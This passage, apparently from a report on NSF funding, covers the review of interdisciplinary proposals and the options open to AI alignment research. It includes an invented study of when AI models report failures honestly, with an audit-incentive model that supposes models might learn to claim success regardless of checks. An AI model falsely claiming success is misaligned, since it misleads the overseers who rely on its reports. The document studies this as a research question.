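Short panel summaries could make it harder for a rejected team to improve its proposal. The ecologists on a panel may have liked the economics and disliked the ecology, or the reverse, and five sentences leave little room to explain. Officers are asked in the memo to note significant differences of opinion, and applicants still have the individual reviews. But if the panel never discussed the proposal, those reviews may contradict each other with nothing to resolve the disagreement.

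The memo will probably help interdisciplinary teams whose officer understands the project and has time to find the right reviewers, and hurt those whose officer has neither the knowledge nor the time. No published results yet show which is more common.

### Fewer staff and broader calls

In February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because employees accepted an offer to resign, according to *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026). If the number of proposals stayed the same and the losses were spread evenly, each remaining employee would handle about 54% more proposals. NSF also removed layers of management and said it intended to start hiring again.

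NSF's chief management officer told the Board that it was hard to recruit reviewers in fields with small research communities or rapidly developing technologies. New combinations of fields often have the same problem, because the few people who know both fields tend to have worked together. NSF plans to start by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. Looser rules would let more of these people review each other's proposals, and Li's results suggest that their reviews would be better informed but also more biased.

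NSF also plans to issue fewer but broader funding calls. In August 2026 it released 12 calls for foundational research, worth more than $1.5 billion in total. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) shows how they were divided:

| Directorate | Calls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 5 | Mathematics, materials, physics, chemistry, astronomy |
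| Engineering | 4 | Three broad areas of engineering, and wave-based computing |
| Biological sciences | 1 | All of biology, including interdisciplinary projects |
| Computing | 1 | Expeditions in Computing, for ambitious research agendas |
| Geosciences | 1 | Atmosphere, space weather, earth and oceans |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 0 | None |

Broader calls could help teams that work across neighbouring fields. A project that joins cell biology to ecology, for example, no longer has to choose between separate biology calls. The benefit depends largely on how proposals are assigned to panels, because a program officer can still sort them into the same narrow groups as before.

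Projects that cross directorates gain less. In September 2026, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote that discovery-focused calls would advance understanding within "a given directorate's disciplines" (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). The quota study's team could apply to the biology call, which explicitly accepts interdisciplinary projects, but its economists had no matching call.

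### The planned closure of the social science directorate

The National Science Foundation's SBE directorate provides almost two thirds of federal funding for basic social, behavioral and economic research at universities, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* puts the figure at 64%.

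The Trump administration first asked Congress to cut SBE's funding in its 2026 budget proposal. Congress refused, and in the report accompanying NSF's January 2026 appropriation, it told the agency not to cut SBE's budget by more than 5%. On 3 April NSF's leaders announced that they would close the directorate in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The agency's budget plan would move SBE's support staff and any of its grants that "align with Administration priorities" to other parts of NSF, according to The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026).

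NSF had begun to wind down the SBE directorate before the fiscal year started, leaving it out of the August calls and not replacing program officers who left. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) adds that the latest call for NSF's graduate fellowships excluded SBE and removed political science, public policy, international relations and several other subjects from eligibility. These exclusions could leave fewer researchers able to join or review interdisciplinary projects later.

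On 9 November 2026 two researchers and three scientific societies sued NSF in federal court in Massachusetts over the closure of SBE, its social science unit. *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the closure a unilateral decision that violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. They also allege that NSF did not consult the National Science Board, released the university scientists on assignment to SBE, and reassigned nearly all of the unit's permanent staff. The missing calls for proposals and unreplaced officers are consistent with these allegations.

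The Board itself cannot object. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations and one of the plaintiffs, reported in *What is Happening at the National Science Foundation?* (2026) that all the Board's members had been dismissed by May. They had recommended inviting reviewers from more disciplines three months earlier.

There was no reported ruling in the case by early December 2026. Congress had not agreed on a 2027 budget, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to COSSA's *Issue 23 (December 1)* (2026). The Senate's draft bills would keep funding for science agencies flat or raise it modestly, rather than make the steep cuts the administration proposed. If Congress leaves the bills until January, the new Democratic majorities in both chambers could rewrite them, according to COSSA's *Issue 22 (November 17)* (2026). More money for NSF would not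 necessarily save SBE, since NSF decided to close it only three months after Congress had protected its budget.

If the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) closed, interdisciplinary teams would lose a source of grants and its help with proposals sent to other directorates. An ecology program officer with a proposal that is half economics could no longer ask SBE to share the cost or suggest economists as reviewers. The biology directorate might still fund the project, but the proposal would have to satisfy biologists, and the whole grant would come from that directorate's budget.

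Moving economics and psychology officers to the biology, computing and engineering directorates could help them work more closely with the scientists whose proposals need their expertise. But NSF has promised to move only some of the grants, and it has already released many of the people who could have advised its other directorates. A few social scientists spread across the agency would also struggle to judge proposals from the whole range of their disciplines.

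### Experiments with other kinds of review

In the September statement, Stone calls NSF's merit review the gold standard but says other models may be better at identifying some worthwhile research, such as projects that "span disciplinary boundaries". NSF will experiment with golden tickets, which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that might otherwise fail because panels seek consensus. It will also experiment with distributed review, which is meant to reduce administrative work and speed up decisions.

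NSF will also let more researchers ask for awards of five years or longer. This could help new interdisciplinary teams, which are often slow to start. For exploratory ideas, NSF is expanding short grants with applications of only a few pages. A short application is quick to write but leaves little space to explain an unfamiliar combination of fields.

The statement gives no dates or budgets for the new review models and does not say whether NSF will compare them with ordinary panels. Without that comparison, a high success rate for interdisciplinary proposals could just reflect how much money NSF had set aside.

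### What NSF's records show

NSF reports how many proposals it receives and funds, and how it reviews them, but it publishes no equivalent of the Australian figures on how success rates vary with the mix of fields in a proposal. Researchers have used its records to study narrower questions.

Porter and Rossini found that reviewers of interdisciplinary proposals to NSF tended to give higher ratings to proposals from applicants in their own discipline. This suggests that the officer's choice of reviewers affects the result. An economist who leads the quota study might do better with two economists as reviewers than with two ecologists.

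The result seems to conflict with Boudreau and colleagues' medical school experiment, but that was a blind competition within medicine. NSF's reviewers know the applicants' names and may come from quite different disciplines, so Porter and Rossini's findings are closer to Li's at the National Institutes of Health. NSF officers also chose the reviewers, whereas Boudreau and colleagues assigned them at random. If officers found closely matched reviewers more easily for better proposals, the ratings would show the same pattern even without favouritism.

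Porter and Rossini also give an example of how hard it is to judge a team from its proposal. One NSF reviewer praised the "exemplary staffing plans" of a project that then changed staff so often that nobody could identify its leader. This is only one case, but interdisciplinary proposals depend heavily on promises about who will work together.

Nichols (2014), in *A topic model approach to measuring interdisciplinarity at the National Science Foundation*, examined how to identify interdisciplinary projects. NSF had applied a topic model to the awards it made from 2000 to 2011. The model finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Nichols used the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) as a case study and measured an award's interdisciplinarity by how its text was spread over topics from different disciplines.

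The shares of each topic can be used in the same way as the percentage weights on an Australian application. If the text of the quota study were 60% ecology and 40% economics, its Simpson diversity would be $1-(0.6^2+0.4^2)=0.48$, whatever the applicants called it. The weakness of this method is that it measures words, so a computing proposal with two pages on possible uses in economics might look interdisciplinary even if no economist would work on it.

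Nichols's data covered only awards, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate, but NSF could run the same kind of model on its rejected proposals too. If the Australian penalty of about 0.23 standard deviations applied at NSF's 2024 success rate, interdisciplinary proposals would succeed about 20.5% of the time instead of 27.5%. One year of records would be enough to detect that difference, because even if only 2,000 of the 40,000 proposals were interdisciplinary, the margin of error would be less than 2 percentage points.

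The success rate of co-reviewed proposals is a poor measure of whether co-review helps, because program officers choose which proposals to co-review and may do so after seeing the reviews. Suppose a program receives 100 interdisciplinary proposals and funds 20. If officers seek co-review only for the 40 with the best reviews, and 16 of those are funded, the success rate is 40% for co-reviewed proposals and about 7% for the rest. Co-review would appear to help a great deal even if the same 20 proposals would have been funded without it.

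It would be better to compare how often officers recommended interdisciplinary proposals with how often they recommended other proposals that had similar reviews and panel rankings. This would separate the officers' judgement from the reviewers'. NSF could also compare decisions before and after December 2025, but the shutdown backlog, staff losses and the changes at SBE all came within about a year of the new rules, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to the rules alone.

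## What the evidence implies for AI alignment proposals at NSF

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Some alignment questions need philosophers, economists or lawyers as well as computer scientists, and disciplinary panels may undervalue proposals on those questions. Many other alignment questions need only machine learning expertise, and machine learning researchers can judge proposals on them well.

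### Which alignment questions cross disciplines

A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison is designing algorithms that detect when a system receives data unlike its training data. NSF funded the project in the first round of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. An Australian applicant could have given the project a single field code, which would make its interdisciplinary distance (IDD) 0, with no predicted penalty.

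Learning from human preferences is harder to study within one field. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. But suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. Economists who study collective choice have worked on this problem for decades. Philosophers ask whether people's approval is the right goal at all, since people also approve of flattery.

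Economists also study incentives. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and how that behaviour changes if designers make the system remember or forget. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes their project in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Game theory applies when several AI agents interact, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. Hammond and colleagues (2025) provide a taxonomy of the risks in such settings.

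Auditing is partly a computing problem. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop, lists among its research questions how to build monitoring algorithms that check AI systems against formal requirements. But deciding who may inspect a company's model, how much they may see and what happens if the model fails also requires law and political science.

The workshop report calls for "cross-disciplinary" methods, but the four communities it proposes to bring together (human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models and formal methods) all work largely within computing. The Australian measure would still count some of these combinations as interdisciplinary. A proposal split evenly between two groups of fields in the same division could have an IDD of 0.67 and a predicted success rate of 16.5% instead of 20.5%. At NSF, one directorate covers all four communities,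 which should make such projects easier to place than one that includes a philosopher.

### An invented proposal on honest reporting

Suppose four researchers want to know when AI models report honestly on their own work. A computer scientist will train models on tasks they sometimes fail and measure how often they report failing. An economist will work out which rewards and checks make reporting failure worthwhile, using mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties produce a desired result. A philosopher will explain what honesty means for a machine, and a law professor will write a rule for auditing models' reports.

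The economist's model can be quite simple. Let $R$ be the reward for claiming success, $r$ the reward for admitting failure, and $F$ the penalty for a false claim that an audit exposes. Auditors check a share $q$ of reports and detect a false claim with probability $d$ when they check it. A model that seeks the highest expected reward will admit failure if

$$r\ge(1-qd)R-qdF,\quad\text{or}\quad qd\ge\frac{R-r}{R+F}$$

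With $R=10$, $r=2$ and $F=30$, the right-hand side is 8/40, or 20%. If audits always detect false claims, auditors need to check one report in five.

If the philosopher argues that a true but misleading report is also dishonest, and audits catch only half of those, the auditors would have to check two reports in five. The experiments might also show that models don't respond to the audit rate at all, perhaps because they have learned to claim success regardless of the chance of getting caught. The formula would then be the wrong basis for the rule. A reviewer who looks at only one part of the project would miss most of what makes it worth funding.

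### Applying to Future Computing Research

The obvious place to apply is the computing directorate, CISE. *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), NSF 25-543, covers 11 programs, and NSF expects to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards. NSF still listed it as the latest version in August 2026. Applicants may submit at any time, but the next target date is 4 February 2027.

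NSF welcomes "interdisciplinary research that spans more than one of these programs". The programs are all in computing, although Human-Centered Computing also draws on the social and behavioral sciences. Applicants start the title with the acronym of the most relevant program, followed by any others, but there are no acronyms for economics, philosophy or law. The honesty project's title might begin "RI: AF:", for Robust Intelligence and Algorithmic Foundations, and officers from both programs would consider it.

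The proposal would suit Robust Intelligence best because that program supports computational research on intelligent systems in realistic settings. Algorithmic Foundations funds the theory of algorithms, and some theorists in that field work on mechanism design. Human-Centered Computing covers how people and technology together shape the risks of computing, so its reviewers could judge whether auditors would understand the models' reports.

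Co-review with SBE, the social science directorate that NSF plans to close, could once have filled the gaps. SBE's programs included economics, law and science, and science and technology studies, which also supported philosophers of science. The table compares what reviewers from the computing and SBE programs could probably judge, based on the subjects those programs cover.

| Reviewers from | Could judge | Would probably miss |
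|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Training methods, controls, measurements | Whether the definition of honesty is defensible |
| Algorithmic Foundations | Proofs in the incentive model | Whether trained models behave as it assumes |
| Human-Centered Computing | Whether auditors can use the reports | Errors in the economics, limits on legal powers |
| Economics (SBE) | Whether the incentive model is new and realistic | Flaws in the training experiments |
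| Science and technology studies (SBE) | The account of honesty | Whether the experiments measure it |
| Law and science (SBE) | Whether a regulator could apply the rule | Whether the audit rate follows from the model |

A reviewer may know much more than the program's title suggests. Still, most people in the right-hand column would need help from someone in another row, and the last three rows are no longer available in practice. A panel from Robust Intelligence might conclude that the experiments are sound but ordinary and treat the rest of the proposal as inessential.

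The 2025 call also dropped a requirement for collaboration plans, where teams had separately explained how their members would work together. This saves paperwork, but the honesty team must now include that explanation in the proposal itself. NSF asks reviewers to consider whether a project could advance knowledge "within its own field or across different fields", so the team can fairly argue that its links between fields count as intellectual merit.

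Future Computing Research has two limits that matter for a team of this kind. A project can receive at most $1 million, including overheads, over four years, or $62,500 a year for each of four investigators if they divide it equally. Also, nobody may be a lead investigator, co-investigator or other senior member on more than two proposals in any 12 months across all 11 programs. If one member exceeds this limit, NSF returns the proposal without review. The proposal limit mainly affects the computer scientist, because the philosopher and law professor are unlikely to have other computing proposals.

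### Applying to Expeditions in Computing

CISE also has a program for large multidisciplinary teams. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026) offers up to $15 million over seven years and makes two to four awards in each competition. Its suggested subjects include theories of how to interpret learning systems, ways to steer their behaviour, and risky areas "that no single discipline could pursue alone".

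The review criteria suit the honesty project much better than those of an ordinary computing call. Reviewers must assess the leadership and collaboration plan, including whether the collaboration "promises significant value added". Applicants must show that a set of smaller projects with similar resources could not achieve the same goals. The budget also allows for a slow start, with up to $3 million in total for the first two years and up to $3 million a year for the next three.

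The honesty project is far too small for Expeditions. The team would have to make it one part of an agenda perhaps fifteen times as large, such as a national program on verifying what AI systems report about themselves. Reviewers could judge whether such a program justified the money and whether its leaders could manage it, and they would have less time to argue about whether misleading statements are lies. NSF describes the teams as coming from computing and, where appropriate, "other science and engineering disciplines", which makes the place of philosophy and law uncertain.

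Preliminary proposals were due on 2 December 2026, and the competition runs every other year, so a team that missed the date must wait until December 2028. At the first stage, applicants submit a project description of up to 11 pages and one slide for the panel's discussion. That is very little room for four disciplines, though one good diagram of how they connect may help the panel understand the project better than four separate plans would.

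### What the Australian penalty would cost a team

If the auditing rule counts as economics, the honesty project could have the same mix of fields as the machine learning project in the Australian example. Its predicted success rate would then be 15.0%, compared with 20.5% for a single-code proposal. Giving law its own code would change the prediction by less than half a percentage point.

At a 20.5% success rate, a single-field team needs an average of 4.9 applications for each award, while an interdisciplinary team needs 6.7 at 15.0%. At two proposals a year, which the computing call allows, that would take about 2.4 years for the single-field team and 3.3 for the interdisciplinary one. After four applications, 52% of interdisciplinary teams would still have no award, compared with 40% of single-field teams. These figures assume that every application has the same chance. In practice, some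 teams improve their proposals after rejection, and others keep failing because their idea is weak.

The figures may not apply to NSF, which publishes no comparable data. They come from another country and from 2010 to 2014, before most funders had heard of AI alignment. An excellent team could face a smaller penalty than average, or none, and a sympathetic program officer could overrule a panel that imposed one.

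NSF's overall success rate is also higher, at 27.5% in fiscal 2024. At that rate, the same penalty in scores would raise the average number of applications per award from 3.6 to 4.9 for the most interdisciplinary proposals. A computing program's rate could differ from the agency's.

The team could fare worse at NSF than in the Australian competition, which covered every discipline. There, the philosopher could have led the project and sent it to a humanities panel. At NSF, the team now has to persuade computer scientists. The Australian estimate is therefore best used to plan how many applications to submit, allowing for a large error in either direction.

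### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF has already run one program close to alignment, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which was partly paid for with private money. It was a joint call with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the Good Ventures foundation. The program offered $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

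The behaviours that NSF wanted researchers to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central alignment problem. The call also covered methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, and projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy.

Applicants had to include four labelled sections, on the system's components, the rationale for the safety plan, the plan itself and its validation, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one. Each project had to state precisely what safety meant for the whole system, under what conditions it would hold, and how automated or interactive techniques would establish the degree of safety. The philosopher's definition of honesty could have gone into the rationale, and the experiments into the validation. The auditing rule would have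 fitted badly, because a regulator's powers are not a technique for testing a system. A project of only philosophy or law would almost certainly have failed to meet the requirements.

NSF managed the review and made the decisions. The private funders could observe the review and read proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. The four program officers listed in the call all worked in CISE, so the program had no officer from the social sciences to suggest reviewers.

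In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each. None of NSF's project summaries describes work in philosophy, economics or law. The closest project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is on verifying the output of generative models, and its aims include aligning AI systems with human values and social norms. Others concern power grids, self-driving cars and robots.

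Most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery, according to *Science of Safe AI*. Four computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania shared one award. Tucker reported for the University of Illinois that another team combined mechanical engineering, computer science and electrical engineering. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by the program's investigators, and no title mentions economics, philosophy or law. One talk was about aligning the norms of agents and humans, a topic a philosopher might well have worked on with them.

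So no philosophers, economists or governance scholars are visibly involved. Some could be, because NSF's announcement lists no investigators and a talk title reveals little about a team's other members. An exact count would require checking the department of every investigator on every award from both rounds.

Even if NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program funded no interdisciplinary proposals, that would not show that reviewers rejected them. NSF has not published how many philosophers or economists applied, and the program's requirements gave them little reason to. In Australia, interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded once submitted, whereas a narrow call discourages researchers from applying at all. Recruiting reviewers from more fields would therefore have changed little unless NSF had also broadened the call.

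The program might still have been a good use of $20 million. Engineering guarantees are valuable, and a small program can reasonably concentrate on one kind of work. NSF has since archived the call.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications. Total funding reached £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

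AISI first assessed every application for its relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks refining their plans with a research sponsor, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The sponsor could help an interdisciplinary team find gaps between the parts of its proposal before the reviewers saw it, and NSF's ordinary process doesn't offer this help. A sponsor could also steer unusual projects towards AISI's own view of the problem.

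The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but a single project may draw on only one. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the institute's agenda as questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own. An economist can respond with a project that only applies economic theory to AI, and Bergemann and Morris's project may be close to this. Such a project needs reviewers who accept alignment as a subject for economists, but not a panel that can judge four fields at once.

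This suggests that the honesty project's incentive model might do well with AISI if proposed alone. The whole project might too, but AISI has published no success rates for different mixes of fields, so there is no evidence on whether its process removes the penalty.

The scheme is also closed. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but according to its *The Alignment Project*, a similar program is now unlikely this year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Another British option is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on how safe AI fits into society and, in September 2026, showed the program's funding as open. An American team would need to check whether it could apply.

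### Catastrophic risk as a separate obstacle

Some alignment researchers want to prevent catastrophes, such as humans losing control of powerful AI systems. Reviewers may find this motive speculative and mark a proposal down for it. This would be separate from the interdisciplinary penalty, because it could affect a proposal that involves only machine learning. An interdisciplinary study of how people rate chatbots could also incur the penalty without mentioning catastrophe.

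The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program shows that a team can often describe the same research in terms of either advanced AI or more immediate safety problems. Open Philanthropy classed its grant for the program under potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF's call referred to "tail risks", extreme events and systems in high-stakes settings such as healthcare and finance. Whatever its members believe about more distant dangers, the honesty team could truthfully say that a hospital needs to know when its software has failed. This framing could weaken the research if it led the team to drop experiments that matter only for much more capable models.

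A funder could measure the two obstacles separately by preparing four versions of a proposal, with one field or several and with an everyday or a catastrophic motive, and assigning them to reviewers at random. Suppose the single-field version with the everyday motive scores 5.0 on average. If the catastrophic motive alone lowers this to 4.6, adding fields alone lowers it to 4.7, and doing both lowers it to 4.3, then the two effects are independent. A team that had done both could recover 0.4 points by changing only its motive, but would still lose 0.3 for combining fields.

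### Splitting, leading, co-review or going elsewhere

The honesty team could split the project into separate proposals for each field, so that each would get reviewers who understood it. If three proposals each had an independent 20.5% chance, the team would have a 50% chance of winning at least one but less than a 1% chance of winning all three. The team would probably end up with one part of the project and no money to connect it to the others. At NSF, the economist and philosopher would also struggle to find a funding call for their parts.

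The proposal could instead lead with machine learning and give the other fields smaller shares. With 90% machine learning and 10% economics, the IDD would fall to 0.36 and the predicted success rate would rise from 15.0% to 18.2%. Park and colleagues' finding that disciplinary grants supported the most successful interdisciplinary papers also gives this choice some support. But the computer scientist might then adopt whatever definition of honesty was easiest to measure, and the philosopher would join after the experiments had begun. The gain in success rate is also uncertain, since changing the weights on a proposal does not necessarily change what reviewers dislike about it.

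Asking for co-review keeps more of the project intact. The team can name two or more computing programs in the title and discuss the fit with their program officers beforehand. NSF also invites applicants to suggest reviewers, so the team could propose an economist who has worked on AI and a philosopher who can follow the experiments, though officers don't have to use the suggestions. With co-review, the team loses some control over who reviews the project, and each program may decline it on the ground that it belongs to another.

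Applying to another funder makes sense if it has the right reviewers, but the team would have to fit a new set of priorities and might face much worse odds. The Alignment Project funded 7.5% of first-stage applications, or about one in 13, although only shortlisted teams had to write full ones. If the scheme is temporary, a new collaboration may also have nowhere to apply when its grant runs out.

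For a February 2027 application, the team's best choice is probably to lead with the experiments under Robust Intelligence, ask Algorithmic Foundations to co-review the incentive model, and pay the philosopher for a small but essential part from the first year. The definition of honesty determines what counts as a lie in the experiments, so it is the part that can least be delayed. The auditing rule can wait for results, and the law professor would have to look for separate funding.
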